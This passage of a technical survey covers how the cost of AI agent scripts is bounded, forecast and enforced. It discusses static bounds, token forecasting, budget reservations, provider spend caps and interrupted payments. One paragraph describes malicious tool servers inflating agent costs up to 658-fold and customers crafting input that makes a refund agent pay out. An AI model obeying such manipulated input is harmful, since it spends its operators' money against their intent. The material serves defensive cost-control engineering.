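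The researchers tested this with GPT-6 Astra on 70 chains of 16 maths problems, in which each problem used the answer to the one before:

| What the model received | Input tokens per chain | Chains with every step correct |
|---|---|---|
| The whole chain in one call | 1,311 | 64 of 70 |
| The full history at each step | 35,124 | 65 of 70 |
| Only the result needed, with a check on each answer | 3,217 | 70 of 70 |

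The check makes it hard to tell how much the shorter context helped accuracy, since the other two methods had no check. The single call used the fewest input tokens, but the harness could not catch a mistake halfway through.

Keeping less information can also increase the number of calls, because the agent may have to recompute results. The paper proves this for a computation that produces *n* results and then reuses each one in a scrambled order. If the context and memory together hold *m* results, the minimum number of model calls is proportional to *n*²/*m* + *n*. This minimum is proportional to *n* when the harness has room for all *n* results, and gets closer to *n*² when it has very little room.

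Some of their formulas give averages, which can't cap the cost of a single run. For example, suppose a harness repeats each step until a perfect checker accepts the answer, and the model is wrong 4.9% of the time, the rate the researchers estimated for another test. A 16-step chain then takes 16/0.951 = 16.8 model calls on average, but the number of calls has no upper bound because any step could fail any number of times.

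A limit of three attempts per step gives an upper bound of 48 calls. If errors were independent, the chance that some step failed all three times would be about 0.2%. The true chance could be higher, because the researchers found that some points in a chain produced far more errors than others.

### What defeats the analysis

Several common features of agent scripts prevent an analyser from finding a bound. Programmers can usually fix them with a small change:

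| What the script does | Why the bound fails | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Loops over a list that a service returns | The list can have any length | Process only the first *N* items |
| Runs code that a model writes during the run | The code does not exist when the analysis takes place | Analyse each piece before running it, and limit the number of pieces |
| Starts sub-agents | Each sub-agent can start more | Limit the total number, or divide one budget among them |
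| Chooses a function by name as it runs | The analyser can't tell which function will run | Allow only listed tools, and charge unclear calls at the highest price |
| Reads its limits from a settings file | Someone can change the file after the analysis | Include the settings in the analysis and fix their values |

A script that runs generated code needs a limit on the number of programs it runs and on the cost of each. If it may run at most five programs, and a checker rejects any program with a cost bound above $2, the programs can cost at most $10 in total. The model calls that write the programs also cost money, even when the checker rejects the result, so the number of rejected programs needs a limit too.

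An agent can start other agents, called sub-agents, to handle parts of a task, and their number can grow very quickly. If each agent may start five others, down to three levels below the original, there can be 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156 agents. A 20-step agent from the example above costs at most $1.125, including 500 output tokens per step, so 156 of them cost at most $175.50. If the limit is instead five sub-agents per step, each agent can start 100, so there can be 1,010,101 agents, which together can cost more than $1.1 million.

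Dividing the parent's budget is simpler. An agent with $10 might give $2 to each of four sub-agents and keep $2 for itself. Each sub-agent can divide its $2 again, but the total stays at $10 however many levels there are. This follows the rule for credits in AARA, where a program can split credits but not copy them. The method requires setting money aside before a sub-agent starts and enforcing each share during the run.

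Python makes this analysis harder because a program can change almost anything while it runs. It can build a function's name from text, load new code or replace one function with another. If an analyser can't identify a call but can narrow it to the refund script's three tools, it can assume the call costs $50, the highest possible amount. It can't put a safe limit on the cost of a call that could go to any Python function, because that function could start a loop or contact another paid service.

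### Analysers and interpreters for agent scripts

Liu built a tool that checks agent configurations for mistakes without running them. Its 26 rules include warnings for a loop with no step limit and for an agent that has no tool for ending its work. Step limits are among the facts needed to calculate a price, though the tool does not calculate one.

Liu ran an earlier version on 835 configurations from GitHub, and it found at least one error in 786 of them. Most of these agents were probably not broken, because developers often put settings missing from the configuration in Python code. In a sample of 50 reported errors, 23 were about settings that the program supplied elsewhere. An improved version of the rule on stopping found 88 agents with no way to finish and no step limit, and 95 that could stop only by reaching a step limit.

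Liu added an analyser that searches the Python code for the missing settings, and it cleared 22 of the 23 false alarms. The analyser looks for simple patterns, such as a constant assigned to a variable, so it would not find a limit that the program computes at run time.

Parmar's workflow engine takes the other approach and restricts the language. A workflow can call a tool, loop over a list, run steps in parallel, pass results from one step to the next and collect results for an agent to review. The language has no `while` loops, so every workflow finishes if its lists are finite and its tool calls return. If someone declared a maximum length for each list, an analyser could bound the workflow's calls with the rules for the refund script, counting every retry. The engine checks a workflow's structure before saving it, but does not calculate its cost.

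The language also has no conditionals, because Parmar thinks the agent should handle branching. So the refund script's test for "refund" can't be a workflow step, although a payment tool could do the test itself. Starlark would fit better because it allows conditionals but still rules out open-ended loops. A platform could supply the three tools as functions and let the analyser multiply the loop limits.

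Developers who want to keep a model-driven loop can use a framework with built-in limits. The framework that Symbolica documents can limit the number of rounds, the output tokens per round and the output tokens for a whole run. With 20 rounds of at most 500 output tokens each, the output costs at most $0.15 at our prices. All three limits are off by default, and none of them covers input tokens, which can cost $0.98 in the same 20 rounds.

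## Forecasting cost when a model chooses the steps

A step limit caps what an agent can spend, but most runs end long before reaching it. In *TokenCast*, Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026) had agents repair bugs in real software, with limits of 500 model calls and 30 million tokens per run. In one of their two setups, the median run with GPT-5.4 took 21 calls and 245,400 tokens, less than 1% of the token limit.

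An analyser can't give a much tighter bound from the code alone. The agent's code is the same for a one-line fix as for a long investigation, and the model's output determines when the loop ends, so the bound is 30 million tokens in both cases. A forecast can also use the task description, records of earlier runs and the progress so far, so it can estimate how many tokens a particular run will use.

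### How much token use varies

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, measured the resources coding agents use. They ran eight models four times on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real GitHub issues with tests that check the fix, for a total of 16,000 runs.

Input tokens accounted for most of the cost because the history kept growing. In a closer study of Claude Sonnet 4.5, input read from the provider's cache was the largest item in every phase, both in tokens and in dollars. An output token costs far more than a cached input token (80 times as much at the GPT-5 prices that the study lists), but there were far fewer output tokens. A forecaster therefore has to predict how many calls the agent will make and how much text its tools will return, which matter more than the length of the model's answers.

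Across the four runs of each task by a given model, the highest token count was typically about twice the lowest, and in extreme cases 30 times. Four runs are a small sample, so a fifth could easily fall outside that range. Using more tokens often didn't improve the results. Success rates rose slightly from the run with the fewest tokens to the next and then levelled off, and in runs that used many tokens the agents kept reopening and re-editing the same files.

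Experts' ratings of a task's difficulty predict its token use poorly. Of the tasks that experts expected to take a programmer under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour. One model's token use is also a poor predictor of another's. Kimi K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens per task than GPT-5. The models also differed in how long they continued when they were not making progress. Compared with the tasks that every model solved, the 100 tasks that no model solved took less than half a million extra tokens with GPT-5 and about 2 million extra with Kimi K2.

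### Asking the model for a forecast

Bai and colleagues also tested whether an agent could forecast its own token use. The agent could read the code and run the existing tests. It had to estimate how many input and output tokens each phase of the bug fix would use, without making the fix. Each model made three predictions per task.

The predictions were only loosely related to actual use. The best correlation, for Claude Sonnet 4.5's output tokens, was 0.39, which accounts for about 15% of the variation between tasks. For input tokens, which affect the bill more, the best correlation was 0.38, from Kimi K2.

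Correlation doesn't measure bias, since a model that always predicted half the true figure would have a correlation of 1. All eight models predicted too few tokens, especially for input, where predictions stayed low even when the true number was in the millions. GPT-5.2 used less than 6% as many tokens on the forecast as on the task, but Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 used more than twice as many on the forecast. Newer models may forecast better, as the correlation rose with each generation of Claude Sonnet.

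### Updating the forecast during a run

To predict how many tokens a run has left to use, TokenCast learns from records of finished runs instead of asking the model. Ouyang and colleagues collected 11,712 runs by six models on 240 tasks covering software repair, web-style search, exam questions and long documents, then trained sets of decision trees on the records.

The method divides a run into segments and describes each one with three numbers. For a segment that starts with an input of *L* tokens, *n* is the number of calls, *g* is how much the input has grown by the end, and *b* is whatever the segment uses beyond *nL*. If segment B follows segment A, the *b* of the two together is

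*b*_A + *b*_B + *n*_B · *g*_A

The last term accounts for the text that A added, which every call in B processes. If A adds a 4,000-token file and B makes five calls, the file adds 20,000 tokens to B's total.

TokenCast predicts the remaining tokens in two ways, directly and by combining segments, and another model corrects the result. It forecasts before the run and again after every call, using information such as the size of the last input, the items left on the agent's to-do list and the number of calls since the agent last made progress. The forecasts for a typical run take about 33 milliseconds of computing in total and need no calls to a language model.

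The researchers compared TokenCast with the self-prediction method from Bai and colleagues and with TRAIL, EGTP and TIE, three methods for predicting the length of a single response, which they adapted to whole tasks. They also included a simple guess, the median of past runs. The table gives average errors in tokens for GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench Verified:

| Method | Total, forecast before the run | Remainder, forecast after each call |
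|---|---|---|
| TokenCast | 144,000 | 80,000 |
| Self-prediction | 152,000 | 126,000 |
| TIE | 157,000 | 119,000 |
| EGTP | 160,900 | 117,000 |
| TRAIL | 165,300 | 115,000 |
| Median of past runs | 179,000 | 130,000 |
| *Average number of tokens to predict* | *475,600* | *286,300* |

Before a run, TokenCast's average error is 30% of average use, only a fifth lower than the simple guess's. Across all models and task types, its forecasts before the run were on average 2.2% worse than the best rival's in each case. Its forecasts made after completed calls were on average 27.8% better than the best rival's, and they beat every rival in every case. TokenCast is therefore much more useful for monitoring a run than for deciding whether to start one.

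TokenCast also gives a range that should contain the true figure 90% of the time. In tests on tasks that the agents repeated many times, the range given before the run contained it 82% of the time, compared with 52.7% for self-prediction. On types of task that were missing from its training data, TokenCast's error in predicting the remaining tokens was 1.47 times that of self-prediction, but 20 examples of the new type reduced the ratio to 0.85.

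To see whether the forecasts could save money, the researchers replayed 288 recorded runs under seven budgets. They stopped a run as soon as the tokens already used plus the forecast remainder exceeded the budget. This used 21.3% fewer tokens on average than letting each run continue until it hit the budget, and the same share of runs finished, meaning they reached their recorded end, whether or not they had fixed the bug. With a budget of 277,000 tokens, for example, 59.7% of runs finished under either method, but average use fell from 210,400 tokens to 165,000.

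### Recognising that a budget is too small

*BAGEN* tests whether a model can recognise partway through a task that it will exceed its budget. It first records a run without enforcing the budget, then replays the run to the same model and asks for a range, or "impossible", after every turn. It can score every answer because the complete run is already recorded. The tests covered five models and four kinds of task: the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, searches for facts, SWE-bench, and a simulated warehouse business with limits on money, time and storage space.

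The predicted ranges usually missed the true figure. On successful SWE-bench runs, the share of ranges that contained it ran from 6.5% for Qwen3 235B to 44.3% for GPT-5.2 Instant. The best result on any task was 50.2%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro on the warehouse task. Underestimates outnumbered overestimates in all 20 combinations of model and task. On the warehouse task, the models mostly predicted storage space better than a straight-line projection, which assumes that each remaining turn will use as much as the average turn so far. For money, the projection was often just as good.

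The models were also slow to predict failure. In runs that failed, they still rated success as possible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and that share fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run. Even so, stopping at the first "impossible" rating would have saved 28–64% of the tokens in failed runs, while lowering the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

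Training improved the yes-or-no answers more than the estimates of the amount. After a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, was trained on Sokoban, its judgments of whether it could finish were right about 90% of the time, up from 25.5%. Its ranges contained the true amount 47% of the time, up from 10.5%. Training on the warehouse task brought that rate to 78.5%, but models trained on one task kept at most 36% of their score when switched to another.

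### Forecasts and bounds as grounds for approval

On an ordinary run, a forecast is much closer to the actual token use than a bound is. The bug repairs with GPT-5.4 used 475,600 tokens on average, about 29.5 million below the limit of 30 million. That gap is roughly 200 times TokenCast's average error.

To guard against the rare expensive run, a cautious buyer can add a margin to the forecast. *Green SARC* (Besanson, 2026) describes a gate that approves an action only if the forecast plus a margin fits the remaining budget. One way to set the margin is conformal prediction, which uses past errors. If 95% of past actions used at most 3,000 tokens more than their forecast, the margin is about 3,000 tokens. On real data, 95.2% of actions stayed within the forecast plus this kind of margin, close to the 95% target, compared with only 92% for a margin that assumed errors follow a bell curve.

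The 95% guarantee holds only if new actions resemble the old ones, and it applies to each action separately. Over 200 model calls, it allows an average of ten overruns of any size. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2026) points out that this kind of coverage does not automatically bound cost. Controlling only average spending gives an even weaker guarantee. When Besanson tuned a spending penalty so that the average met the budget, 91.5% of simulated runs exceeded it.

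Hostile input can make past runs irrelevant. *Beyond Max Tokens* (2026) describes malicious tool servers that raised the cost of a query by up to 658 times in an emulator, while the agent still completed its task correctly. The refund script has a similar weakness. If one complaint in five usually ends in a refund, a forecast for 200 complaints might be $2,000. If customers discover a sentence that makes the model answer "refund", the script could pay out $10,000. The bound allows for this, but a forecast from past queues would not. The learned GraphQL estimates had a similar problem, levelling off when the queries became more extreme.

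Suppose a company lets an agent attempt a bug repair only if it expects the run to use at most 600,000 tokens. Ouyang and colleagues recorded a run that repaired a fault in xarray, a Python library. Before the run, TokenCast forecast that it would use 194,638 tokens, with a range of 104,782 to 333,912. The whole range is under 600,000, so the forecast supports approving the run, but a rule that uses the bound of 30 million tokens would reject it.

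The run used 243,371 tokens, so approving it was right. The bound would have rejected it, along with the other 287 GPT-5.4 runs in the budget test, because they all had the same limit, although about 90% used no more than 604,000 tokens. If the bug reports come from the company's own staff, the forecast is the better basis for approval, because a moderate overrun would cost little. At the prices in the previous section, 600,000 tokens cost about $1.90 when 99% of them are input.

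The bound matters more if strangers can submit bug reports, because someone could write one that keeps the agent working until it reaches the limit. For a simple bound, every token has to be priced at the output rate of $15 per million, so 30 million tokens cost $450 and a hundred such reports could cost $45,000. The company can resolve the disagreement by lowering the limit to 600,000 tokens. If the harness refuses any call that could cross that limit, no run can cost more than $9, and the bound satisfies the company's rule. Based on the recorded runs, about one repair in ten would then stop before it was finished.

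## Budgets enforced while the script runs

Many meters can't guarantee a limit, such as the $9 limit on a bug repair, because they check only what the agent has already spent, not what the next call could cost.

### Counting, refusing and reserving

Suppose an agent has spent $0.99 of a $1.00 budget. Its next model call could cost up to $0.384, as in the refund script with a cap of 25,000 output tokens. A meter that only counts finished calls lets this one through, and the total may reach $1.374. Anthropic's *Claude apps gateway spend limits* describes such a meter for companies whose developers share one account. The gateway checks a developer's spending before each request and adds the request's cost after the response. If the database that holds the totals doesn't respond within two seconds, the gateway lets the request through by default, so the cap isn't enforced while the database is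 down. An administrator can set the gateway to refuse requests instead.

A stricter meter adds the next call's maximum cost to the total spent so far, and refuses the call if the sum is over the budget. This is enough when calls run one at a time. But if two calls that could each cost $0.384 start together with $0.50 left, both pass the check, even though together they could cost $0.768.

A reservation prevents this by subtracting a call's maximum cost from the available budget before the call starts. The first call leaves $0.116 available, so the meter blocks the second. If the first call costs only $0.10, the meter settles the reservation by returning the unused $0.284.

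### A reservation step by step

Zhang (2026), in *Agent libOS*, presents software that runs agents and controls their access to models, files and outside services. Its budgets count calls, tokens and bytes, among other things. Suppose an agent has 10,000 tokens left and makes a model call with at most 3,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens. The software handles the call in four steps:

1. It checks the agent's permissions, reserves 3,500 tokens and saves a record of the planned call. Nothing has gone to the provider yet.
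2. It checks the permissions again and sends the request.
3. It classifies the result as successful, failed or unknown.
4. It settles the reservation.

The amount it charges depends on what happened:

| What happened | Tokens charged | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| The call finished and used 2,100 tokens | 2,100 | 7,900 |
| The request certainly never left the machine | 0 | 10,000 |
| The connection dropped, and the call may have run | 3,500 | 6,500 |

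If the machine crashes before saving a call's result, the software finds the call in the saved record when it restarts, but the provider may or may not have carried it out. The software never assumes from a crash or timeout that the provider did nothing, and it never repeats the call automatically. If programmers have set up a way to request a receipt from the provider, the software can use that to check. Otherwise the outcome stays unknown.

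Charging the maximum protects the budget, but it doesn't show what the provider did. This hardly matters for a model call. But if the refund script's `pay` call has an unknown outcome, a meter that counts dollars would charge $50 either way, and someone still has to find out whether the customer has the money.

Zhang warns that the software's counters do not measure money or the exact number of requests. The software reserves tokens once per agent call, but one call may take several requests to the provider. A bound on the refund script has the same problem when a client library retries requests internally.

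### How agents overspend

*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) cites a case from late 2025 in which two agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a $47,000 bill. Sajjad Khan's *Token Budgets* catalogues 63 incidents, most of them much smaller, from 21 open-source projects for building or running agents.

Khan started with projects that had at least 1,000 stars on the code-hosting site GitHub. Each also had to offer a cost or token limit, or have a public bug report whose title mentioned overspending. Khan then searched their bug reports for terms such as "budget", "runaway" and "infinite loop". Of 167 candidates, 110 gave a loss, a specific cause or an admission from the project's maintainers. Besides the 63 confirmed incidents, these include 28 gaps that maintainers acknowledged, 14 requests for budget features and 5 mixed cases. The causes below cover all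 110:

| Main cause | Reports |
|---|---|
| Retry loops | 27 |
| Costs that users could not see properly | 22 |
| Growing context | 13 |
| Stored data that raised costs | 13 |
| No working budget feature | 12 |
| Agents that start other agents | 11 |
| Settings that the software silently dropped | 6 |
| Images and other media | 6 |

These counts are rough. A second person classified the reports independently, and the two raters agreed only moderately on causes (a kappa of 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement), but much better on report type (0.84).

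One user reported a loss of about €2,000, the largest in the catalogue. Another spent $235 in four days on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Maintainers fixed several of the bugs within a day or two, but only after they had cost someone money. Khan found no case in which anyone stopped an overrun before a user paid, although a search for overruns would probably miss such cases.

The catalogue can't show how common overspending is, because Khan chose projects partly for having public reports of it. It also leaves out closed-source products and reports in languages other than English. As a check, Khan examined 20 popular agent projects chosen without the cost keywords, and found likely cases in 12 of them. No one else reviewed that classification.

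### A budget that a program cannot copy

Khan also wrote a library for Rust in which a budget has an affine type, so a program can use each budget value at most once. Spending from a budget uses up the old value and returns a new one for the remainder. Splitting a budget uses up the original and returns two smaller ones. In simplified form, with a budget of $5:

```
(a, b) = split(budget, $2, $3)
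start(researcher, a)
start(writer, a)        # error: the program has already used a
```

The compiler rejects the last line, so the program can't run until the programmer replaces `a` with `b`. AARA's credits follow the same rule, but AARA also proves how many credits a program needs. Khan's types don't predict how much a program will spend. The program enforces the cap with ordinary arithmetic as it runs. Before each call, it subtracts an estimate of the call's maximum cost from the budget, and refuses the call if too little is left.

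| Property | What ensures it |
|---|---|
| No code copies a budget | the compiler |
| No code spends the same budget value twice | the compiler |
| No code uses a budget after splitting it | the compiler |
| Only approved code creates new budgets | the compiler, using a list that the operator maintains |
| The next reservation fits in the remaining budget | a subtraction during the run |
| The reservation covers the call's real cost | nothing; it depends on the estimate, the output cap and the prices |
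| The provider reports the true cost | nothing |

Khan wrote nine short programs that each break one of the compile-time rules, and the compiler rejected all nine. These rules apply to the source code, and Khan leaves open whether the compiled program always respects the cap, although no test run exceeded it.

The weakness in the last row of the table matters in practice, since users of one agent framework have reported missing or wrong usage figures. In a simulation where the provider reported half of the true usage, 666 of 1,000 sessions went over budget. When it reported a fifth, every session went over budget, by an average of 138%. Comparing the total with the provider's billing records after every three calls cut that average to 23%.

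### Where the compiler's check helps

Khan tested the types by having three sub-agents call a model at the same time under one small budget. The amounts below are in units of $0.00001. Each call cost 23 units, and the versions that reserve money set aside 31.

| Version | Budget | Calls made | Amount spent | Runs over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python, shared counter without a lock | 60 | 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
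| Python, shared counter with a lock and reservations | 60 | 1 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust, budget split three ways | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust, budget split three ways | 100 | 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |

The version without a lock checks the budget, waits for the model's reply and then records the cost. While the first sub-agent waits, the other two check the same unchanged total and start their calls. A lock makes the check and the reservation a single step, so no other sub-agent can check the total in between. The fault occurred in all 30 runs, but the runs were nearly identical, so this result shows that the fault is real but not how often it occurs in practice.

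A Rust version with a lock also stayed within budget in all 30 runs, so careful programmers can get the same protection without affine types. The types also stop the faulty version from compiling. For a single agent, a four-line Python counter with the same estimates stayed within budget in all 30 runs too, so the types made no difference to the result.

The table also shows that caution can leave budget unused. A budget of 60 would have covered two calls at 23 each, but the locked version made one and the split version made none. Khan's default estimate, based on the length of the request in bytes, reserves 4–6 times the actual cost. A minority of calls raise its average to 6.2 times, but its median is 2.51. An adaptive estimate has a median of 2.11, a modest improvement for a typical call. Counting the tokens exactly lowers the ratio to about 1.0–1.1 but adds roughly one to two seconds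 to each call.

Settlement returns the surplus, so high estimates matter most when many calls run at once or the budget is nearly spent. In a trial with 40 tasks and a cap of $0.05, Khan's library completed 22 tasks and refused 18. It spent $0.0404, leaving about a fifth of the budget unused.

### Sharing one budget among several agents

Ye and Tan generalise budget splitting. Their "contract" for an agent lists its task, its tools, its limits on resources and time, and the conditions for success and for stopping. An agent can write contracts for other agents, but the budgets it hands out must not total more than its own. Ye and Tan suggest holding back 10–15% for unexpected needs and returning unspent budget to a shared pool.

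In a test of the rule on 50 research topics, three agents shared 100,000 tokens, and the budgets handed out never added up to more than that total. But one agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the monitor stopped it, because the monitor counts a call's tokens only after the call returns. Keeping the budgets within the total therefore limits token use only if each agent also reserves the maximum for each call.

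In another experiment, agents wrote and revised code for 70 programming problems, once with a contract and once without.

| | With a contract | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Token limit | 50,000 | none |
| Maximum rounds of revision | 3 | 6 |
| Average tokens used | 3,461 | 34,606 |
| Problems solved | 52.9% | 60.0% |

The contract reduced token use by 90%. The token limit probably contributed little, since the average run used less than a tenth of it. The limit on rounds and the regular messages about the remaining budget are more likely causes. Runs with the contract solved 37 problems instead of 42. This difference was not statistically significant, but a sample of 70 is too small to rule out a real loss.

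Sharing one budget is harder when agents run as separate programs. Microsoft describes a bug in TokenOps, its system for giving each agent run its own budget. Two agents shared a limit of $2, but each kept its own count, starting from zero, so together they could spend $4. *Global Coherence* (2026) proves that agents that check only their own spending cannot protect a shared budget. With a budget of 10, two agents can each correctly approve spending 6, for a total of 12. The solution is either to keep one shared total or to divide the budget in advance, though dividing it means an agent can't use what another has left over.

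Microsoft chose a shared total for TokenOps. Reading it over the network before every call takes time, so by default TokenOps checks a local copy and updates the shared total after the call. Agents running at the same time could still overspend in this mode. A stricter mode reads the shared total before every call.

TokenOps also tries to help a run finish within its budget before stopping it. When a run has spent about 80% of that budget, the system switches to a cheaper model and tells the agent to answer with the information it has. In 27 trials, average spending fell from $0.068 to $0.014 per run, and the number of runs that finished within the limit rose from 18 to 26. Those figures don't measure whether the answers were correct.

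### Limits at providers and payment services

A meter inside a script works only if every paid call goes through it. Providers can enforce limits on their own servers, where a faulty script can't bypass them. OpenAI's *Spend limits*, Anthropic's *Rate limits* and Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* describe the current options:

| Provider | What a monthly limit can cover | Known gaps |
|---|---|---|
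| OpenAI | an organisation or a project | spending can slightly exceed the limit before enforcement takes effect |
| Anthropic | an organisation or a workspace, which is a subdivision of its account | a limit on the default workspace may miss some usage, including Anthropic's managed agents |
| Google Cloud | one service in one project | calls in progress run to completion, and the customer pays for any overspending |

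OpenAI also offers spend alerts, which send a notification but don't stop spending. For Gemini models, Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* describes a delay of about ten minutes before a cap takes effect. In that time, a hundred agents each spending $0.10 a minute can spend another $100.

Monthly limits are also a poor fit for single runs. One faulty run can use up a $500 limit, and every other program under that limit then stops until the next month or until someone raises it. For this reason, Microsoft recommends a separate budget for each run.

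A script should recognise the error that a provider returns at the limit, and stop completely. Anthropic warns that retrying will fail until access resumes. Suppose the refund script reaches its limit after 100 complaints, but treats each refused model call as an ordinary failure, tries three times and moves on. It will still buy an order history for each of the remaining 100 complaints, at a cost of at least $1, with no model to read them.

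Payment services can limit purchases. Stripe's *Issuing for agents* describes a virtual card for agents that works only with certain kinds of business, such as airlines and hotels. Its example sets limits of $100 per purchase and $1,000 a month, and each attempted purchase needs approval as it happens. Stripe's *Spending controls* warns that a business can later add tips and fees that take the total over the limit. Card limits also don't cover refunds, so the shop would need a separate limit on the account it uses to refund customers.

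### When a cap stops a script halfway

A cap can do harm by stopping a script halfway, because the script can't reverse its payments the way Ethereum does when a transaction runs out of gas. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that creates an invoice, updates a business record and notifies the customer. If the agent is stopped early, the customer isn't notified, but restarting from the beginning may create a second invoice.

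The best remedy is often to put the irreversible actions last. The refund script can go through all 200 complaints and save its decisions without paying anyone. If it decides on 40 refunds that total $1,640, it can check that exact amount against the budget before making the first payment. If the cap stops the script while it is still deciding, the shop has lost at most $15.90 in fees and has paid no refunds.

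*Atomix* (2026) automatically holds back irreversible actions, such as sending an email, until the whole task is ready. If the task fails, Atomix cancels those actions and undoes reversible ones where it can. In tests, it blocked all 500 messages that should not have gone out and released all 500 valid ones. *Cordon* (2026) similarly groups an agent's calls into one transaction and releases their outside effects only after checking the task as a whole.

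An agent can't hold back an action if it needs the result to continue. For example, it may have to pay a deposit to get the booking number it needs for the next step. The agent may be able to cancel the booking later, but cancellation can fail or cost money, so the budget needs to allow for that. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run for long periods, found a way to roll back actions in only 27 of 435 works.

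A script that must act as it goes can reserve enough of its budget to finish each unit of work before starting it. One complaint costs at most 3 × $0.0265 = $0.0795 in fees and $50 in refunds, provided a retry can't pay the refund twice. If less than $50.08 remains, the script stops before starting the next complaint. It should also save a list of the complaints it has finished, so a later run can continue from where it stopped.

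None of this resolves a payment whose outcome is unknown. Sending the same request again is safe only while the payment service still recognises its identifier as a repeat. Zhu and colleagues point out that checking first whether a refund exists can also mislead, because the service may correctly report that there is none while the original request is still in progress. A new request with a different identifier would then pay the customer twice.

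They tested whether advice from a planning program helps agents recover from such situations. Agents reached a confirmed, safe completion in 30 of 58 simulated cases with the advice, compared with 9 of 58 with the evidence alone. The planner had a complete list of the ways each service might behave, which an agent in ordinary use would rarely have.

### Using a bound and a meter together

If a platform has a sound bound before the script starts, it can reserve enough for the whole run. The meter then has no reason to stop the script halfway, as long as the bound's assumptions hold. A platform could handle each script as follows:

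```
bound = analyse(script)
if bound is unknown:
    run under a meter and hold back irreversible actions
else if bound fits the budget:
    reserve the bound and run under a meter
else:
    lower one of the script's limits and analyse it again
```

Suppose the shop allows $10 for fees. The refund script's bound is $15.90, so the platform rejects it and returns the formula, 200 × 3 × $0.0265. Allowing two attempts per call instead of three lowers the bound to $10.60, which is still too high. Keeping three attempts but handling only 125 complaints lowers it to $9.94, so the platform accepts the script, and the other 75 complaints can wait for another run. The agent can make this change itself before the script makes any paid calls, much as a Kubernetes user adds a maximum list size to a rejected rule.

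The refunds need a separate check. With safe retries, 125 complaints could produce $6,250 in refunds. If the shop allows $2,500, the script needs a limit of 50 refunds. This limit can also leave work unfinished, but the programmer chooses where the script stops and what happens to the customers it hasn't paid.

Reserving the full bound ties up money that the run will probably not need, but the platform can release some of it as the script proceeds. Once the script has handled 100 of its 125 complaints, the other 25 can cost at most 25 × $0.0795 = $1.99 in fees, so the platform can keep that amount reserved and release the rest of the unspent money. If a script does nothing irreversible, the platform could instead reserve only the forecast cost, because stopping the script early would waste money but leave nothing half done.

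The meter is still useful when there is a bound, because it tests the bound's assumptions. If fees pass $9.94, something has happened that the analysis ruled out. Perhaps the provider has raised its prices, or a client library is retrying calls on its own. The platform should stop the script and report the discrepancy, since the same error would affect other scripts' bounds. To catch hidden retries, the meter has to count requests as they leave the client library, not just the calls in the script.

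When the analyser can't bound a program's total spending, it may still be able to bound the most important part. Suppose an agent chooses its own searches until it finds the best price for a component, then places one order of at most $200. The analyser may find no limit on the number of searches, but it can show that the program orders only once. The platform can then reserve $200 for the order and meter the searches against a $5 budget. If the searches use up the $5, the run stops without placing the order.
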